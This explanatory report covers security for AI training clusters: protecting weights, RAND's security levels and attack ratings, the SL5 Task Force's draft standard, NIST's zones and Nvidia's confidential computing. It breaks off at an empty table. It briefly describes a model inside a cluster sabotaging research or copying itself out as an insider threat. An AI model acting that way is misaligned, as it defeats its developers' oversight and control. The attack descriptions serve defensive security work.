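# Machine, network, physical, personnel and supply-chain security for AI training clusters

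## What a training cluster holds and who might attack it

A training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do the arithmetic for AI) connected by fast networks so that they work as a single machine. AI companies use clusters to train models and then to run them for users. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors therefore have to guard their clusters against thieves and saboteurs, some of whom work for governments. Security engineers often divide this work into machine, network, physical, personnel and supply-chain security.

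### From storage to the user

Weights that are not in use sit in storage, where encryption works well. A thief who steals a disk cannot read the weights without the key, but an administrator or program with both read access and the key can.

To run the model, the host, an ordinary server with its own processor and operating system, fetches the weights file, decrypts it and copies it to the attached accelerators. The weights are usually readable in the host's memory during this process, so anyone who controls the operating system can take them. An intruder can also attack below the operating system, through the server board's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. It can change boot settings and install firmware (a component's built-in software) independently of the main system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from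 the US standards agency NIST, ranks firmware among the most significant threats to these sites because malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

Model weights have to be decrypted inside the accelerator because the chip cannot multiply encrypted numbers at any useful speed. They sit unencrypted in its compute cores and in the high-bandwidth memory packaged beside them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, singles out both places for protection against physical tampering. Code running on the accelerator can read the weights there, and the host can too unless the accelerator's hardware blocks it. On shared machines, the next customer may find remnants of the weights if nobody cleared the memory after the previous job.

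A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so developers spread it over many. These exchange partial results and weight updates at every training step, using short links such as Nvidia's NVLink within a rack and networks such as InfiniBand between racks. If the hardware does not encrypt a link, an attacker who taps the cable or compromises a switch can capture the traffic. Much of the traffic also uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor, so security software on that processor has little chance to inspect the transfer. Some developers now train across several sites at once, which sends similar traffic over long-distance fibre.

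An attacker could also steal the weights from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run that training software frequently writes to storage. Checkpoints are needed because hardware in a big cluster fails daily and sometimes hourly, by Guo and Tomlinson's account, and one failed machine can halt a run that has lasted weeks. Each checkpoint contains the weights at that moment, so a long run leaves many copies, and a late one on a badly guarded disk is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Weights were also still sometimes kept on researchers' laptops, according to the talk *Security* by Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard.

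Once the model goes into service, hosts load the weights again onto the accelerators that answer users, where they stay readable for as long as the service runs. Users send requests and receive answers through a gateway, so they never touch the weights. Some researchers need direct access to the weights, either to fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it after training, or to study its inner workings. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, lists five settings where a developer has to protect the weights: training, research, internal use, public service, and installation on another organisation's premises. In the last setting, the other organisation runs the model, presumably on hosts that its own administrators control.

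### What there is to steal, alter or stop

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits, and fits on a single drive either way. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Someone who steals a model avoids the training cost and pays only to run it. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

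A terabyte is still a lot to smuggle out unnoticed, and RAND treats the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. Research methods lack this protection because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and Thiergart points out that an algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code. A rival that gets those secrets can speed up its own research and plan better-informed sabotage.

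Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues list four kinds of asset: the models, the research and software behind them, the inputs and the outputs. They use confidentiality (no theft), integrity (no tampering) and availability (no disruption), the three traditional aims of computer security. Which aim matters most depends on the asset. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so it is often no longer secret, and poisoning is a greater danger than theft. In a poisoning attack, someone plants material that corrupts the model or gives it a hidden behaviour.

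A competitor who collects enough of a model's outputs can use them to train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that AI companies based in China were doing this to leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries through the model's normal interface and doesn't need to break in, so protecting the stored weights does not prevent distillation.

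Computing time is also a target. An attacker can waste it by flooding a service with computationally heavy requests, or stop it by interfering with power and cooling. Thiergart argues that sabotage would remain a threat even if foreign developers caught up with American ones and had less reason to steal. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a lead could grow very quickly, and a developer delayed by weeks might never catch up. This is conjecture, but it explains why people who first focused on theft now worry about disruption as well.

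### Why ordinary data-centre practice falls short

Most data centres run a mixture of machines on unrelated jobs, but a training cluster has many racks of the same accelerator with the same firmware and drivers, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them. Moving a terabyte at night would look suspicious on an office network, but a cluster moves terabytes all the time. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the scale and speed of this traffic make monitoring and anomaly detection very hard. They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. Damage done by a careful saboteur could be mistaken for this kind of fault.

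AI researchers write new code every day, and much of it has to run where the weights are stored. This makes a training cluster harder to restrict to a short list of approved programs than a bank's payment system. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose allowing only tested and signed code on the machines that hold the weights. Among the experts RAND interviewed, the high-level measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most were also the most controversial.

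Guo and Tomlinson write that intense demand for AI hardware has produced a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain", and that organisations often adopt new equipment and tools faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them.

### The five domains

- Machine security concerns the hosts and accelerators, their firmware and the code that runs on them. Guo and Tomlinson point to research in which Rowhammer, a technique for corrupting memory through repeated access to nearby cells, worked against GPUs and badly degraded the accuracy of the models on them.
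- Network security governs which systems can exchange data, inside the cluster and with the outside. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, recalls.
- Physical security covers buildings, racks, cables, power, and the signals that equipment gives off. It can fail over something very small: RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A rival state may prefer to damage the whole site, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that data centres will draw more attention from such adversaries as they spread.
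- Personnel security is about whom a company hires, what it lets them reach and how it watches them. Thiergart's example is a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.
- Supply-chain security deals with whatever comes from outside, including chips, software libraries, data and contractors. In December 2022 attackers got a malicious package called torchtriton into the software that PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, depends on.

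Real incidents do not always fit into just one of these categories. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. That was a failure of the supply chain, personnel control, or both. The group reportedly gained access to the model, which is different from copying its weights.

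### Attackers, and RAND's five levels

States have the most to spend. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in the US defence budget for 2020, an FBI director's testimony implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and estimates of $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

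Weaker attackers are also becoming more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to empower adversaries with fewer resources. In 2026, for example, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They took control of two employee accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*), as part of a bug-hunting programme and not a theft (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). A model inside the cluster could also act against its operators by sabotaging research or copying itself out, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues class as a form of insider threat.

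RAND sorted attackers by the resources behind an operation and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
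| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

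A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" attackers in its class. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

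RAND designed the scale to address only the theft of model weights, not tampering or disruption, so a developer's level is weak evidence of how well its training runs would withstand sabotage.

### The level developers have reached

The newest estimate comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

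Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair about precision, since an outsider can miss both good controls and bad gaps. It matters less to the overall conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its own August 2026 risk report that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. The company and its critics disagree about whether it has finished SL3, but neither puts it at SL4.

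Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 had been that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. The two estimates rest on different methods, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that the leaders moved up by less than one level in eighteen months.

No confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights had occurred by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of a then-leading model leaked irreversibly. Thefts could also have gone undisclosed or undetected. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone finds them.

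## Three ways to divide the security work

A developer that wants to move from SL3 towards SL5 has to divide the work into parts that someone can own, pay for and finish. The Security Level 5 Task Force divides it by domain, with separate programmes for chips, networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. RAND lists the ways an attacker could steal a model. NIST maps the computing system and describes what each part does and what threatens it. The three schemes lead to many of the same defences, but they differ in who is responsible for each one, what a company has to order first, and which gaps it is likely to notice.

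### By domain: the Security Level 5 Task Force

The Task Force started in March 2025 and belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. When it published its draft standard a year later, its technical side had about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, and a second group of industry security leaders advised it. The people named in the acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

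The group wants companies to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to operate at that level today. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Such a company would get more and more of a model's value from internal research and less from paying customers. A rival state would have strong reasons to steal the model or stop the work.

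The attacker in the draft is at the top of RAND's scale, with 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to try insiders, suppliers, break-ins, network attacks, side channels (unintended signals, such as changes in power use, that reveal what a machine is doing) and inputs designed to mislead AI systems.

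The main reason to divide the defence by domain is timing. An accelerator's security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence them. Secure buildings also need years of planning. A serious vetting programme needs trained investigators, lawyers who know each state's privacy rules, and perhaps government help. A chip company, a construction firm and a personnel department have different skills and deadlines, so it makes sense to give each job its own team, budget and schedule.

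In a list of attacks, a single entry can involve several of these suppliers. To stop an eavesdropper from reading traffic, for example, a company may need encrypted links from the chip maker, protected conduit from the builder, and encryption boxes from two network suppliers. RAND counts eavesdropping as one attack, but the company has to place each of these orders, and it has to order the chips years before the rest.

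The draft sets out five streams of work. The network stream isolates the protected network from the outside and puts the systems that touch the weights into weight enclaves, which are smaller networks with their own isolation. The physical stream adapts ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. The machine stream calls for accelerators that can protect the weights even from their own host. The personnel stream sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The supply-chain stream covers where hardware comes from and how outside data is screened, because a poisoned dataset can carry an attack, as a tampered chip can.

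Most of the detailed requirements form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies and many high-security organisations use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills some of them. For instance, one control requires access vestibules (small spaces between two sets of interlocking doors) at locations the organisation chooses. The Task Force's version requires them at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, an area where people may store or process protected information. Thiergart and colleagues adapt 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's families in this way, so a company that already follows SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would add. The building requirements have their own chapter because the catalogue has no direct equivalent for them.

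The 43 controls in this first version cover only the work that takes longest to arrange, and a company would need many others to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map later versions to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The five streams do not correspond to the ten families. A machine-security team would have to collect its requirements from at least five families: device identity under authentication, memory isolation under communications protection, signed firmware under system integrity, tamper resistance under supply-chain risk, and the contract with the chip maker under acquisition. The catalogue helps an auditor check that nothing is missing, but an engineering manager planning the work will probably find the streams more useful.

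The Task Force's organisation did not match its standard either. Its working groups covered machine, network, software, supply-chain and personnel security. The standard has no software stream, but it does have a physical stream, and no working group had that name. The project's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists four areas in its stated goal of "cyber, physical, insider, and supply chain security". The draft's appendix of open questions has six headings because it treats cryptography separately.

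Thiergart and colleagues do not explain why they dropped software. The most likely reason is their focus on lead times, since a company can rewrite a program much faster than it can build a shielded hall. Some software requirements also remain in other streams. For example, the machine stream includes the rule that accelerators run only signed code, and the network stream includes the ban on unapproved programs beside the weights.

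The number five therefore reflects what this version covers and how one group chose to organise itself. A company could justify four or six domains just as well, as long as it assigned every part of the work to one of them. Software is the part most likely to be overlooked, because the company's own training code and the tools that build and release it have no obvious owner among the five streams. Yet the experts RAND consulted gave even criminal groups a 60 to 80 percent chance of exploiting flaws in machine-learning software at an ordinary technology company.

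### By attack: RAND's list and ratings

A company can complete many security projects without knowing which attackers it can now stop. RAND tried to solve this problem in its 2024 report by starting with what attackers do. It wanted companies and governments to share an understanding of how much protection security measures actually provide, because a mistake by one company's security team could harm many people elsewhere. It also warned that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others.

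RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence (including bribery and extortion).

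RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of a real attack that used it, or if several experts testified to such attacks that were not public. It also included some newer methods, especially AI-specific ones, when most of the experts who commented thought them likely to work. The list is therefore fairly conservative. It contains few purely theoretical attacks and omits methods that no one consulted had heard of.

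RAND then estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector. The weakest class is one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. The second is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, the third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and the fourth is 100 people with a year and $10 million. The strongest is the 1,000-person operation that the Task Force later adopted. The third class also includes insiders, who have far fewer resources than the ten professionals but much better access. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

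These are eight of the 38 sets of scores from RAND:

| Attack | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribing someone or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
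| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means an attack has at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at each security level. If an attack scores above 1 for a class of attacker, a system meant to stop that class needs a defence against it. For example, evading physical access controls first scores above 1 for standard state operations, so the defences against it start at SL4. RAND adjusted the results in further discussions with experts.

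States also stand out on nine vectors, which score 1 for all three weaker classes and higher for at least one class of state operation (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table contains nine). Four are physical: evading access controls, defeating hardware protection, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Getting a spy hired and pressuring the organisation itself both involve people. The other three are side channels, backdoors in security products, and extracting a model through its answers. None of the nine is an ordinary software break-in, which criminals can already manage. This supports the Task Force's decision to make physical and personnel security full domains at SL5, although RAND did not design its ratings to settle that question.

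#### How much the ratings can bear

The ratings are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists, eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. It asked for estimates, showed the experts its tentative scores, collected their objections, and held workshops where they could debate each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may rest on a few opinions. RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion because some answers were ranges or remarks that it could not average. It discarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker known to have carried it out.

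The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence operations, and more about states than about weaker attackers. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attacks that matter most at SL4 and SL5. Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific attacks.

RAND scored each attack against an assumed average technology company with SL1 protection, adding a particular defence only when the attack was aimed at it. OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or just below SL3, so many of these attacks should be harder against them than against the company RAND assumed. RAND is less clear about the attacker. The note under its table describes an arbitrary member of each class, but the accompanying explanation describes the member best able to carry out the attack. Choosing one definition over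 the other could considerably change a score for the class that combines crime groups with insiders.

Even a score of 1 can leave a substantial risk, because attackers can try again. If a state made ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each, it would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts would not be fully independent and a company that catches one will look for others. RAND makes the general point about repeated attempts, and it estimates that the most capable states can run standard operations more than 100 times a year.

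Some of the scores are out of date. In 2024 the experts gave distillation a 20 to 40 percent chance of success even in a standard state operation, but by September 2026 US agencies were accusing Chinese companies of it. RAND had marked all the AI-specific attacks as likely to change quickly.

RAND sorts attacks into nine categories, but it groups its recommended measures for each level under different headings, including weight security, the security of the network and other assets, model resilience, personnel, testing and incident response. Physical security appears twice, once for the data centre and once for the offices. A company can use the list of attacks to see what it has to withstand, but it still needs another way to assign the work.

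#### The same method applied to research secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These secrets are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief only one model, a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief has the computers and engineers to build.

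The new list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and specific to secrets that people can see, hear or remember: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model collect and leak secrets. The other 38 include some changes from the old list. For example, they omit password cracking and add seduction and leaks through coding assistants.

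Twenty experts took part, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. They judged several attacks feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. These included using exposed passwords, deceiving staff, and tampering with outside software that the company uses. Experts in 2024 had given amateurs the lowest score for that kind of software attack. However, the two sets of scores are hard to compare because the later experts gave yes-or-no answers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score from the later group may therefore reflect wide agreement that an attack is possible rather than a high chance that it will work.

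Protecting research secrets requires a different balance of security work from protecting weights. Participants in the workshop named human intelligence as their greatest concern, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made compartmentalisation their central principle, which means that each person and system should hold only part of the secret. A cap on outgoing data can't stop an employee from explaining an idea over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore use separate scales for the two assets. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets. A single security level for the whole company, or a single budget for each domain, would hide that choice.

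### By zone: NIST's map of the computing system

NIST's scheme comes from supercomputing. One earlier NIST publication divided scientific supercomputers into four zones, and another adapted the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to these machines. In SP 800-239, a draft from July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson apply the same four zones to AI data centres and look for how the data centres differ from supercomputers.

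- The **access zone** is where users, administrators and outside data come in. It contains the gateway that receives requests to a model and the machines that move large datasets in and out.
- The **management zone** holds the job schedulers, identity systems and monitoring tools with which administrators run everything else.
- The **computing zone** holds the accelerators, their hosts and the fast networks between them.
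- The **data storage zone** holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.

The advantage of this approach is that it follows how operators already build and run large systems. An engineer can point to a machine, say which zone it belongs to, and list who should be able to reach it. Each boundary is also a natural place for a check. Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway a critical chokepoint and suggest that high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves. They report that supercomputing centres have received the earlier adaptation of the catalogue well, so NIST can build on rules that people already use.

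Zones are particularly useful for showing how far an intruder could get. An attacker who takes over one computing server initially controls only that server, but one who reaches the management zone may be able to change the firmware and boot settings of thousands, because the management controllers on the servers' boards all connect to that zone through a separate network. Under the Task Force's scheme, the machine team would presumably handle the controllers' firmware and the network team would handle the network around them, so both might miss the full danger.

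The draft deliberately leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff, and the operational technology (the computers that run power and cooling) to a related initiative. It still lists supply-chain attacks and insiders among its threats, and it counts autonomous AI agents as insiders. Some of its 14 threats and challenges concern a type of component, such as firmware, and others a type of attacker, rather than one of the four zones. The map describes the system well, but an operator cannot yet use it to see which threats to deal with in which zone.

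Guo and Tomlinson also use "AI data center" interchangeably with the data centre's computing environment. If NIST's final guidelines keep that usage, a company could truthfully say that its AI data centre follows them even though nobody has examined the fence, the cooling system or the cleaners.

The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Tomlinson works, is responsible for the wider framework. The programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists his talk on a security standard framework for AI data centres in the same session as talks on the Task Force's overlay and on an SL3 standard from RAND. The groups behind all three schemes are now writing standards, so their different ways of dividing the work could end up in contracts and audits.

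### Other ways to cut it

Workshop participants split into four discussion groups: computing infrastructure, facilities, supply chain, and standards and guidelines. The facilities group covered construction, power and operational technology as well as physical and personnel security. Combining the last two makes sense for guards, visitors and maintenance crews, because the same badges and escorts control both the people and their access to the building. It works less well for AI researchers, who may never visit the data centre and can do great damage from an office. A company that put staff vetting under the facilities manager might vet electricians well and neglect the people with access to the model weights.

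The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) divides the work by the gaps in existing standards. The foundation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and the international ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a single-owner cluster that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards suit the environments they were designed for, but that none were designed for AI training. It grouped the gaps under six headings: internal traffic, the management systems, hardware and its suppliers, checkpoints, detection and response, and physical security, including leaked signals.

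Two of these headings would be easy to overlook under the Task Force's five streams. A checkpoint is both a backup and a copy of the model, so there are good reasons to keep it easy to reach and good reasons to lock it away. Detection and response also involves every domain. The foundation warns that shutting down a suspicious part of the cluster wastes expensive computing time. Someone needs the authority to decide whether to do it, and a company with five separate security programmes may not have given that authority to anyone.

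The Foundation for American Innovation includes sophisticated insiders in its threat model but has no separate heading for personnel, because its gap analysis looks for missing rules. A problem can be serious even where plenty of rules exist. Like the Task Force, the foundation recommends overlays on the existing catalogue, so it agrees with the domain approach on the form of the standard but disagrees about what to work on first.

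### A technician plugs in a device

Suppose an operator has hired an outside firm to replace failed servers. One of the firm's technicians plugs an unauthorised device into a server in the hall where the weights are in use, and an alarm goes off. He may be a spy, he may have taken a bribe, or he may be trying to find out who owns a memory stick he found in the car park.

All of these have precedents. RAND cites a news report that a mechanic brought in the Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, on a USB device. RAND also describes how attackers disguised as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. In 2008 malware reached the US Defense Department from a USB device that someone had picked up in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

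**In the Task Force's scheme, the physical team would be responsible for the incident.** The server is in a Red Zone, where an outside technician may work only if someone with SenL-5 clearance escorts him continuously and logs everything he does. If the technician plugged in a device, either the escort failed or nobody was there. But the physical team cannot fix the problem alone. The personnel team decides who qualifies as an escort, and the supply-chain team writes the contract with the technician's employer. The machine team has to stop a compromised host from reading the weights from the accelerator, and the network team has to stop the device from sending anything out.

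The example also exposes a gap in the draft, since none of the 43 controls deals specifically with the ports on an ordinary server. The catalogue has a control that requires devices to identify themselves before they connect, but the Task Force's version applies to accelerators. The older standards that later versions will incorporate may well fill the gap. Banning all plug-in storage would not work, because the draft requires staff to carry large transfers between weight enclaves on encrypted physical media. The machine team would have to distinguish approved drives from unapproved ones, and the physical team would have to know what an approved drive looks like.

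**In RAND's scheme, no one owns the incident until someone finds out why it happened.** If the technician was honest and an attacker had left the device for him to find, it counts as the planting of a portable device, which scores 4 for a criminal group. If he was an impostor, it is direct physical access, which scores 3. If someone paid him, it is bribery, which scores 4, and if attackers had compromised his employer, it is a supply-chain attack, which also scores 4. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Training and locked ports help against an honest mistake but do little against bribery. RAND's measures for the site include searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on devices near the weights at SL4. RAND leaves each company to decide who carries them out.

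**In NIST's scheme, the administrators of the computing zone would be responsible for the server, and the security operations centre in the management zone would investigate the alarm.** They would want to know which port the technician used, because a device in one computing server threatens that server first, whereas a device on the management network could threaten all of them. This is the most useful information in the first ten minutes, when someone has to decide how much of the cluster to disconnect. NIST's draft doesn't cover the technician, his employer or the door he came through, which belong to the related initiative. If he had plugged the device into a cooling controller instead, the whole incident would fall under that initiative.

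The Task Force's scheme therefore makes responsibility clearest and is the best of the three for setting budgets and placing orders. It is weaker at showing what the teams have collectively overlooked. A company organised by domain could correct for this with little effort by naming one manager responsible for each of RAND's 38 attacks. Any attack without a name is an obvious gap, though it may be more dangerous when several managers each assume that an attack is someone else's job.

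## Machine security: whether the accelerator can protect weights from its own host

If the technician's device compromises the host of an ordinary server, the attacker can read the weights on the server's accelerators. Chip makers sell confidential computing hardware as the remedy. It keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while the machine processes it.

How far a developer can rely on this protection depends mostly on whether the attacker has physical access to the machine. It is a serious obstacle to someone who controls the host's software remotely, though researchers have found holes in it. An attacker who can handle the machine is in a much better position. In 2025 researchers broke the host processor's half of the protection with less than $1,000 of equipment, and AMD, one of the two vendors affected, does not plan to fix the flaw.

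### The protected path

Nvidia's design is the best documented. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it for customers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs many undocumented parts from intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100, a Hopper-generation chip. Blackwell came after Hopper, and Vera Rubin is the newest generation.

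The protection starts on the host, whose main processor must be an Intel or AMD model that can run a protected virtual machine. This is a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's operating system cannot access. The developer's code and weights are loaded into this virtual machine first, and the accelerator then becomes an extension of it. This process has seven steps.

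1. **Root of trust.** During manufacture Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, where only a security processor on the chip can use it. This stops an attacker from passing off a software imitation as a real accelerator.
2. **Secure boot.** Each piece of firmware checks the signature on the next before running it, beginning with code that nobody can change. A compromised host can offer the chip malicious firmware, but the chip won't run it.
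3. **Attestation.** The accelerator signs a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. The host processor supplies a similar report about the protected virtual machine. This catches a genuine chip that is running old or altered firmware.
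4. **Key release.** The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key somewhere else. A key server sends the key into the virtual machine only after the reports pass, so a thief who copies the file from storage cannot read it.
5. **Decryption inside the accelerator.** The virtual machine encrypts the weights under a session key that it shares with the accelerator and leaves them in a buffer that the host can see. The accelerator fetches them, checks them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of that region.
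6. **Encrypted links.** Encryption between accelerators stops anyone who taps a cable or takes over a switch.
7. **Re-encryption on the way out.** The accelerator encrypts its results before they reach memory that the host can read. It adds a tag that reveals any alteration and uses a counter to reject old messages that an attacker sends again. When the job ends it destroys the session keys, so the next user can't decrypt what is left.

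In this mode the accelerator also shuts off its debugging port and gives the server's management controller only basic health data.

The fourth step has two weaknesses. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a good report doesn't show what someone does to the machine an hour later. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checks and a log that reveals tampering. The more serious weakness is that the key goes to the virtual machine on the host processor, which also holds the weights before they move to the accelerator. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to attack the accelerator, and Gu and colleagues conclude that such a break effectively undermines the accelerator's protection too.

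#### What an outside examination found

Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers that an H100 exposes to its host. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent of about four million reads returned zero, which suggests that the firewall works. But 1,042 reads returned values, and Nvidia has not publicly explained what most of the registers do.

The researchers also found flaws in the buffers between the host and the accelerator. The accelerator and its driver encrypt the content of their commands but leave most of the metadata readable. A hostile host can follow which commands are in progress, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. It can also estimate the size of some transfers from how long they take. The researchers did not obtain any weights through these flaws. They reported them to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the metadata as well.

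The study covered only one accelerator at a time, because the test machine did not support confidential computing across several. Part of Nvidia's software is also closed, which prevented an assessment of the path that ordinary GPU programs use. The results are fairly encouraging for a single H100 but provide little evidence about a rack of newer chips.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted from their origin until they are inside the accelerator. The accelerator must cut off the host's access before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting before restoring that access. The host must not be able to override this, even with full administrator rights. Accelerators must also identify each other directly, without relying on the host, and keep their keys in a store that the host cannot reach.

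Nvidia (2026) describes Vera Rubin as a single protected environment covering a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. The three generations compare with the draft's main requirements as follows.

| Demand | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
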